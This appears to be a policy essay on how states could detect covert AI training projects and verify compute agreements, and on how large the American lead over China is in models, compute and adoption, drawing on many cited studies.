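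In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's roughly 200 million. About half the world's total goes to AI research, so open projects together have about 200 times as much computing power as the covert one. The covert project is therefore expected to progress slowly.

A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the paper's estimate that China, if it began preparing a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous proof. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its part of the plan competently. The paper's team does not claim to know how much a state could hide. Its members had different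 intuitions about covert projects, and they say the analysis needs more work.

Even a quarter of 1 per cent could matter, because at realistic speeds 500,000 H100s could do as much computation in a month as xAI used to train Grok 4. A model trained with that much computation would be far behind in 2029 if open developers kept advancing until then, but it might not be if an agreement had frozen them near their 2026 level. The more completely an agreement stops open development, the less computing power a cheat needs to get ahead, so a strict halt requires better detection than a modest slowdown.

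### Power, heat and satellite images

A site with 100,000 H100 chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts. The servers would use about 130 megawatts, or about 10 kilowatts for every eight chips, and cooling would use most of the rest. The site would need substations to bring the power in and, because nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, rows of cooling equipment to take the heat out.

A site's electricity use would be easier to spot in a country that generates little power. A site that would take 5 per cent of North Korea's average output would take only about one part in 8,000 of China's (roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024). National electricity figures could not reveal it in China, although an analyst might still notice a new power line to an unexplained building.

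Satellites can photograph much of this equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests the method on xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has about 200,000 chips. Images show three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and cooling towers. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that Colossus used between 200 and 500 megawatts, and the site's published capacity is 300 megawatts. At that site's ratio of power to chips, the estimate corresponds to about 130,000 to 330,000 chips. This method is accurate enough to tell a giant site from an ordinary one, but not to check a treaty limit of, say, 200,000 chips.

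Satellites are better at following construction. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. Data centres typically take 18 to 30 months to build, so a government that spots a new one early may have more than a year to ask questions about it.

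In both cases, however, the analyst knew where to look. Without that knowledge, even a very large data centre may be impossible to find, according to the report, because the main hall can look like any other industrial building. The report also used sources that a secretive state would not provide. Memphis's public utility had published the locations and capacity of two of the substations. Local residents could compare xAI's turbines with its permits, and aerial photographs showed 35 turbines where the company had sought permission for 15.

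Infrared satellites detect heat, which may help to distinguish a working data centre from a warehouse. A commercial one launched in March 2026 can make out features 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists leaves the question of how well this works on data centres to future research. No satellite can show which model the chips inside are training.

Public researchers miss most AI computing sites, including many that nobody is trying to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of more than 500 systems covers only 10 to 20 per cent of those that exist. Intelligence agencies presumably do better because they have sharper images, intercepted messages and informants, but they do not publish their success rate.

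More efficient chips also make a site with the same computing power harder to detect. If chips did twice as much work per unit of electricity, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need about 70 megawatts instead of 140. Another doubling would reduce that to 35, below the satellite study's threshold of 50 to 100 megawatts for a "hyperscale" site. Smaller data centres can fit inside existing commercial buildings.

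But a state that wants to match the world's best models must keep adding computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, much faster than chip efficiency. Over time, this makes a project that keeps up with the frontier easier to detect, though hiding one that only reproduces last year's abilities gets easier.

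### Suppliers, whistleblowers and spies

A large site also needs many people to sell the transformers, install the cooling, repair the network and recruit the engineers. A supplier may notice an order that is too large for the customer. A sudden halt in published research can be a clue too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb.

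*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a state is keeping to a ban on frontier research. Eight are for covert projects, 12 are for declared organisations, and five are for checking how declared chips are used. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from being created or spreading. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find a covert project. They are also among the few methods that governments could use immediately.

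Governments can reward people who reveal secret programmes. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who expose secret AI projects, with asylum for them and their families. But an engineer in China or North Korea would risk far more by informing than an American banker does. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, stayed secret for about fifteen years even though it employed tens of thousands of people.

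Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Agencies could watch for leading researchers who stop publishing, change employers or move to a remote town. This will work less well as AI systems take over research, and there will also be fewer people who might defect, seek asylum or complain to their families about the work. Scher concludes that once AI can do most of the work, a covert project will need only computing power, so finding hidden data centres will become even more important.

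Inspectors could follow up a tip if a treaty let them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. A similar right to inspect data centres might discourage cheating even if nobody used it, but it would be a weaker deterrent to a state that doubted its rivals would ever do so.

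### Checking what a known site does

Once inspectors have found a site, they have to work out how it uses its chips. One method resembles a financial audit. A site with 100,000 chips has about 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator lists its jobs, and inspectors check that the jobs are genuine and account for nearly all of those hours.

"Nearly all" has to be strict, because if 5 per cent of the hours remained unexplained, the operator could secretly reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 19 months. With 1 per cent unexplained, it would need about eight years.

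Inspectors could test the list of jobs by rerunning some of them on computers that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the listed chatbot answers were false, a random check of 300 would find at least one false entry 95 per cent of the time. Training is harder to sample, because each step depends on the steps before it and the same program does not always give exactly the same result. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* argues that these features rule out a spot check of training that uses little computing power.

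Another method would limit what chips can do by restricting their connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the outside. Such a group could serve a chatbot, since sending text takes little bandwidth. It could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model, because the groups would have to exchange enormous updates. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code.

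*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers of verification. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a trace of their own work | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
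| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared jobs explain the site's activity | Probably needs a separate computing site that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
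| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, and say they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they say states will probably be able to get round the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that the effectiveness of the other three is unclear. Their confidence is therefore in what governments could build, and a government that has to rely on verification next year can take little reassurance from it.

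Several imperfect layers of detection can work better together than any one of them alone. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a violation would escape all three only one time in eight. In practice they may fail together, because a state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

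Scher and Thiergart also call verification of many agreements "likely feasible", even at short notice, if governments have the political will and allow enough access. Most of the methods they describe still need years of development, but physical inspections could sometimes substitute for missing technology. In the later catalogue of 28 mechanisms, Scher remains unsure how easy it would be to verify limits on research.

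The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they share authors. Aaron Scher contributed to three of the four, and Miles Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), contributed to two. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence and so has an interest in showing that states could verify a halt. The study by Baker and colleagues is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. Still, all four studies describe their methods' weaknesses in detail, and none claims that states could reliably verify a ban on frontier training today.

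### Small research projects and weapons

A government can do some important AI research with very little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 analysis in which Barnett found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". One would fit in a single server and use less electricity than a few households do at dinner time.

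An experiment of this kind uses about 10^21 operations and would take eight H100s three or four days. Even an honest audit of a large data centre could miss it. In the example above, the unexplained 5 per cent of one month's chip-hours would cover about 5,000 such experiments.

Small experiments alone do not produce a frontier model. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large training run, so researchers eventually need to test them on a larger scale. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of every large training run for undeclared methods. A state could then still invent a better method in secret, but using it on monitored chips would risk discovery. It could also use the method in a secret data centre, which would then need fewer chips.

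Inspectors would learn even less from examining a weapon's hardware. A drone's camera and computer might let it recognise tanks, or only help it navigate when an enemy jams its satellite signal. To tell which, inspectors would have to examine the software. They could record a digital fingerprint of an approved program and check later that nobody had changed it, but the army could load another program before a mission and restore the approved one afterwards. Constant monitoring would prevent this, but no army is likely to let a rival monitor its weapons during a war.

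Armies also have good reason to keep inspectors away from the software, because someone who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise the tank. Harack and colleagues expect these political objections to persist even with the best verification methods available.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) concluded that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible, because the technology is so widely available, but that states might prohibit particular uses. It pointed to the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which has worked well so far, and to the failed attempts to stop unrestricted submarine warfare. Compliance with a ban on attacks without human approval would be hard to check in peacetime. In war, investigators might find evidence of a violation in wreckage, as Ukrainian engineers did with Russian drones that had no control link, but only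 after the army had used the weapon.

### What it means to find nothing

The more likely a search was to find a secret AI project, the more its failure to find one suggests that none exists. In the race argument, supporters of restrictions may say that nobody has found a secret Chinese superintelligence project, while opponents may reply that a well-run one would leave no evidence.

Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a secret programme. Its search would find such a programme 90 per cent of the time and would never raise a false alarm. In 100 equally likely cases, 20 contain a programme, and the search misses two of them. It also finds nothing in the 80 cases without one. So if the agency finds nothing, the chance that a programme exists is 2 in 82, or about 2 per cent.

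Suppose an agency puts the chance that a secret programme exists at 20 per cent, and its search would find such a programme only 20 per cent of the time. In 100 such cases, 20 would involve a programme, and the search would miss 16 of them. After finding nothing, the chance that a programme exists is still 16 in 96, or about 17 per cent, so the agency has learned almost nothing.

| What the agency is looking for | Belief before the search | Chance of finding it | Belief after finding nothing |
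|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier-scale site | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| A small military project | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| A small military project in a state that already uses AI weapons | 90% | 20% | 88% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the actual detection rates, but the comparison fits the physical evidence. A site with 100,000 chips leaves traces in trade, construction, electricity and staffing, so if a long and well-funded search finds nothing, that is real evidence that no such site exists. A team that retrains a downloaded model in an office leaves few traces, so a government that finds none should hardly change its estimate of whether such a team exists.

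The chance of detection also depends on how long the agency has to search. An agency with a 5 per cent chance of finding a site each month has a 90 per cent chance of finding it within 45 months, but only a 14 per cent chance within three. If the rival could train its model in three months, it would probably finish before the agency found the site. Finding nothing in those three months would also tell the agency little. If it had initially put the chance that a site existed at 20 per cent, its estimate would fall only to about 18 per cent.

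The possibility of false alarms weakens the evidence from an alarm much more than the evidence from silence. Suppose the search wrongly reports a programme in 5 per cent of cases where none exists. If it detects 90 per cent of real programmes, an alarm means there is an 82 per cent chance that a programme exists. If it detects only 20 per cent, the chance is 50 per cent.

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* criticises the *AI 2040* plan, arguing that officials would still have to judge whether a discrepancy in the records was an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, and then decide how to respond. American analysts once suspected that North Korean tunnels held a secret reactor, but the tunnels turned out to be empty. A government under political pressure might dismiss a real warning or treat an innocent mistake as a deliberate violation.

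Imperfect detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies this point from the prisoner's dilemma to AI monitoring. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. False alarms weaken the deterrent because honest states sometimes face the penalty too. If 5 per cent of honest states are punished, cheating raises the risk of punishment by only 15 percentage points, and the penalty has to be nearly seven times the gain.

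This kind of deterrence may work for a company that could lose its licence or its customers. It is less reliable for a government that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage, because even the largest sanction may not outweigh that advantage.

### The secrets that monitoring exposes

Better detection can also make a state less willing to accept monitoring. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) develops this argument from the history of arms control. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was doing, without limiting what either built.

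To check such a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its intelligence services. It might also reveal how a leading company trains its models. Daley adds that a state must consider what a rival could work out from the stored data years later with better AI.

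He describes a resulting cycle in which a state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better AI can speed up the cycle because it helps inspectors both detect violations and extract secrets.

Daley's main precedent is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites of recorded tremors. Moscow worried that they would spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on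 a complete ban. Instead, they signed a treaty that year that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where verification would have required the most intrusion.

Daley says neither number came from a scientific calculation. In an invented example with 50 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better. Even so, science could not settle the matter, because the governments were really arguing about how much risk of cheating and how much risk of spying they would tolerate.

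Opponents of the ban also pointed to a real method of evasion, since an explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker signal. Supporters stressed that digging the cavity is difficult and can leave other evidence. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, in which opponents can present any imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that no agreement could work. Some of these objections will identify real faults, so negotiators can't dismiss them all as excuses.

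The cycle in his argument does little to hinder the search for large sites, because a state can photograph a rival's power lines from space or recruit its engineers without permission. It is a much greater obstacle to checking what a known site computes, because inspectors need cooperation. This limits what an agreement could cover, since restricting how states use their existing sites would require more intrusion than banning new ones.

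Daley does not think anyone can break the cycle completely. He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collect. He also wants experts from both sides to test possible systems before either government commits to a negotiating position. Scientists from many countries did this for monitoring nuclear tests, and a later treaty used their methods, but their work took two decades.

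Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic, arguing that new tools could make rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. A recent trial described in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives this some support. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights or letting Google see the test questions. Both sides approved the code first. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a protected part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

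The trial shows that two cooperating organisations can complete a test while keeping secrets from each other. But Google had volunteered, and the protected area ran on its own hardware. A Chinese laboratory that ran an American test on its own premises would have more opportunity and more reason to tamper with it. The trial also could not show whether Google had a more capable model elsewhere.

### Doubts about a treaty

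Some arms-control specialists doubt that any treaty could keep up with AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. For example, if a treaty limits training computation and a new method halves the amount needed for a dangerous ability, a developer can obey the limit and still build what the treaty was meant to prevent. Some models also become more capable when they spend longer on each answer, which requires no new training run.

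A more basic objection, made in an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, is that traditional arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over chips, factories, skilled people and energy. An AI system with a military use might also run a hospital's booking system, a complication that inspectors did not face when they counted missiles.

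The objection is strong against a treaty on "military AI" in general, but weaker against a limit on large training runs, because those runs need many chips, which inspectors can count. The article lists computing power first among the things countries compete over, and also includes chip factories and energy. Verification researchers propose to monitor all three, and they don't try to count models. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to thousands of chips running for months, which leaves out most universities, hospitals and small companies.

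Harack and colleagues reply that verification can improve quickly once governments want it. New ways of checking missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make possible the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Baker and colleagues add that a crisis can change what rivals will accept, as the Cuban missile crisis did. But if a crisis suddenly made governments want verification, they would have tested equipment only if someone had built it beforehand.

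Some of that equipment now exists as prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system the company is building, which taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, reruns AI jobs and compares the results. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing other methods on H100 servers, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes both its failures and its successes. Amodo sells engineering in this field, so it has an interest in the field's growth. The prototypes also cover only a few racks, and monitoring 100,000 chips in a country that is trying to avoid detection would be much harder.

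A detection system needs to be fast as well as accurate. Daley points out that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model are too late to give warning. Destroying the data centre would not destroy the copies. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that the parties have agreed in advance.

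Monitoring could also do harm. Scher's list includes lie detectors, undercover operations and software that watches researchers' computers, and he warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. American scientists have not shown that polygraphs, the usual lie detectors, are reliable for screening staff. An authoritarian government might welcome a treaty that gave it another reason to watch its engineers, while American researchers could challenge the same measures in court. The United States might then find it harder than China to adopt the checks it wanted China to accept.

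## How large the American lead is and how it could be lost

A restriction can slow American developers and still leave the United States ahead, so people who make the race argument also have to show that the slowdown would end the American lead. The size of that lead depends on what people measure. The best American models are several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States has at least seven times as much computing power as China. But it may not be ahead at all in using AI across the economy.

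### Months of capability

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. It separately compares open-weight models with closed ones. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, uses a similar method but includes unpublished tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. DeepSeek has estimated how far it trails the frontier in a technical paper that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes.

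| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026, from any country | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
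| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 and the leading models | 3 to 6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looks about as good as American models that were then two months old. On those CAISI chose, before it saw any results, the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics contests, close to the best American model. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against 78. Developers can tune a model to published tests, so unpublished ones are better evidence of how it will handle new work.

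The gap also varies by task. In July 2026 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten two of the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

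A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the leader has just improved quickly. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched American models from February on many hacking tasks. But in April, two American models had made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever recorded, so a four-month lag left GLM-5.2 well short of the frontier.

Some reports put the gap close to zero. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says it has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record".

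The Stanford percentage is based on users' votes on the comparison site Arena. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the percentage difference between them means little. A 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that voters prefer GPT-5 to its smaller, cheaper version, GPT-5-mini, by about the same margin. People asking everyday questions may hardly notice a difference that matters a great deal in hard research or hacking.

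Estimates of the American lead in months are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max a score of 145, with a margin of error from 140 to 153, a range that covers American models released almost a year apart. Dating models by public release may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's average because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

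The lead may have grown since the summer. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported in late November that the lead could reach nine months as the United States tightens its rules on overseas computing and American companies block distillation. On one index that combines many tests, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, although the index's method had recently changed. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lead in general ability, though the gap is larger on some tasks and smaller on others.

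### Computing power

Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where they go (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

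These figures give the United States an advantage of more than seven to one. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* also puts it at about seven, and other estimates go as high as nine or ten. The Institute for Progress gets 16 to one because it compares the leading companies in each country rather than the countries themselves. Customs records can miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in, so the ratio of chips each side can use may be smaller than the records suggest.

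China will find the gap in chips harder to close than the gap in models. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an Epoch AI forecast that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. He also cites an estimate that only 26 per cent of the 7-nanometre chips made by China's main manufacturer work, against 90 per cent at TSMC in Taiwan. But chips also need electricity, and American companies could end up with chips they cannot power. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025.

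### Use across the economy

American companies are focusing on building the most capable models, and Chinese companies on adoption and on building AI into machines, according to JPMorganChase. China's six leading AI companies together bring in about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours. But ChatGPT's users live all over the world, so their number is a poor measure of how much American offices and factories use AI. Revenue also leaves out much of the use of Chinese models, because anyone can run the open-weight ones for free.

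Other figures favour China. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world's total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Many of these robots only repeat fixed movements, so the figures show that Chinese factories are willing to automate, but not that AI already runs them. Chinese models often top the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. Epoch AI considers those rankings misleading, since most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

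A limit on training new models would reduce American use of AI only slowly, because many organisations do not yet make full use of the models they can already buy. Rules for employers and hospitals could affect that use sooner.

### Parrack's case that slower research is affordable

People who want American companies to slow down need to explain how the United States could do so without losing its lead. Parrack (2026) attempts this in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation. He assumes that slowing down is good for safety and examines only its effect on the lead. He thinks the real American advantage is in compute, which he puts at nine to one, rather than in models that are a few months better. Slowing down would use up some of the lead in models, but the United States would keep its chips.

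A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work on research. Its research does not speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That is roughly the square root of 3.5. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a laboratory needs four times the compute to work twice as fast.

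An American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese one's speed with 29 per cent of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security or customers. If it used 57 per cent, twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratory, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast as its rival's and its lead would grow.

These results depend on how well developers can divide research among many chips. If speed rose with the 0.3 power of compute instead of the square root, 3.5 times the compute would make research 1.5 times as fast. With the 0.7 power, it would be 2.4 times as fast. The American laboratory is faster in every case, so Parrack's conclusion that more compute brings faster research is more reliable than the figure of 1.9.

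Copying is a more serious problem for the calculation. If the Chinese laboratory can learn from American work, it gets some results without paying for the experiments. An American laboratory that spent only the same amount would then progress more slowly.

Parrack also argues that a country with more compute can put more AI to work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on the chips available to run them. With nine times the compute, the United States could run roughly nine times as many. Parrack says the advantage could reach 17 times if China put half of its compute into research.

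Suppose that China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses half a unit for research, it has half a unit left to run AI for its economy and armed forces. If American research also takes half a unit, the United States has 8.5 left, or 17 times as much. But that figure counts the American research only once, and Parrack says that each American frontier laboratory could match China's research compute. If four did, they would use 2 units and leave 7, or 14 times as much as China has left.

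| American research spending | Compute left for use, starting from 9 to 1 | Starting from 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches China's once | 17 times China's | 13 times China's |
| Four laboratories each match it | 14 times China's | 10 times China's |
| Four laboratories each double it | 10 times China's | 6 times China's |

The correction barely weakens Parrack's argument, because the United States keeps a large advantage in every case. It is less certain that having more models would make up for lower quality. Nine American models may all miss a flaw in a power company's software that one better Chinese model finds. Most American compute also serves private customers, many of them abroad, so the government could not simply redirect it to defence.

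Chinese models are often cheap to run, but American companies can build economical models too, so low running costs may not offset China's shortage of chips. When CAISI compared China's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the test.

Parrack suggests that pacing might not slow the United States down, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. That is possible, but a company that works more slowly can still make the same mistakes, so the delays are better evidence that accidents slow companies down than that a cap on research would prevent accidents.

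### Whether China can concentrate its chips

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American model, so the American lead should not be judged by national totals. Its author, Barath Harithas, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. But he thought China could already assemble 100,000 for one laboratory, as many as the largest American training run used at the time, and might keep up as American companies moved to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000.

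Suppose again that the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If the largest American laboratory has a quarter of its country's total and Beijing gives all of China's compute to one company, the American laboratory has 2.25 times as much compute. By the square-root rule, its research is 1.5 times as fast. If a cap limits the American laboratory to using a third of its compute for research, it has 0.75 units for research and the Chinese company has 1. A cap that seems safe while China's compute is divided among several laboratories could therefore be too low if Beijing merged them.

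Doing this would leave China with few chips for running AI in factories and hospitals, a use its policymakers care about more than reaching general AI first. Alibaba and its competitors would also have to give up computers that earn them money. There is little sign so far that China is doing this, since the largest Chinese training run known as of October had used about a twenty-fifth as much computation as Grok 4.

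Harithas warns that Beijing would try to hide such a project, perhaps by drawing power from an aluminium smelter, and that Washington might learn of a breakthrough one or two years late. But he also thinks that concentrating chips in one project will eventually stop working, because by 2030 a single model may need millions of chips, more than China could collect from smugglers, older purchases and its own factories. His objection is therefore strongest over the next few years. It applies to caps on research compute, but not to a duty to publish safety reports, which would not reduce the compute American laboratories have.

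### If AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI systems took over AI research. Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that every month will matter when research speeds up in this way. If research became ten times as fast, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do today. A developer that automated its research three months before its rival could be years ahead, at today's pace, by the time its rival did the same.

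This possibility no longer looks remote. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 that implies their companies are close to fully automating AI research. They asked the government to prepare ways to pace that research through international coordination, rather than calling for the United States to go as fast as it can.

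Automated researchers also need chips, so automating research favours the country with more chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged AI's effect on research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected it to grow. If it does, the gap in ability could widen even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. CNAS (2025) likewise expects a lead in compute to reinforce itself. If both countries automated research at about the same time, the United States would probably pull ahead.

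The danger for Parrack's plan is that a Chinese laboratory automates its research while American ones are still under a cap. With a tenfold speed-up, it would easily outpace an American laboratory whose extra compute made it only 1.9 times as fast. The United States can safely pace its research only if it can see the change coming and lift the cap in time. A company that had already built and tested the tools for automated research could restart quickly, but one that had to develop them after the cap ended might be too late.

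### How much Chinese progress depends on American work

A slowdown in the United States also slows China if Chinese laboratories depend on American ones. Otherwise, Chinese laboratories keep going and the gap closes. Suppose that China is 6.5 months behind, measured in progress at today's speed, and that American research slows to two-thirds of that speed.

| China's dependence on American progress | Chinese speed after the slowdown | Time until China draws level |
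|---|---|---|
| Complete | Two-thirds of today's | Never |
| Half | Five-sixths of today's | 39 months |
| None | The same as today's | 19.5 months |

The Institute for Progress estimates, based on how AI ability has grown with compute in the past, that a 16-to-one advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

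Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation is then worth two doublings, which is equivalent to making Chinese compute four times as effective. Epoch AI's analysis similarly suggests that distillation can make compute several times as effective, though probably not ten times. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates rely partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model.

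In those experiments, one small model scored 62 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72 per cent for R1, but the smallest scored only 34 per cent. Distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on that test and by far more on a mathematics test. But it cannot easily replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, so Chinese laboratories still need their own chips and engineers.

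Chinese companies have nevertheless copied American models on a large scale. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, and most of them were about programming. A campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges. Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming, which fits the idea that copying helps. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking.

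Knowledge also spreads through published methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer, other laboratories followed within months. But a laboratory copying a method has to find out which details matter and train a model for perhaps three months, while the leading laboratory keeps improving its own. American companies can also read Chinese papers and study Chinese models.

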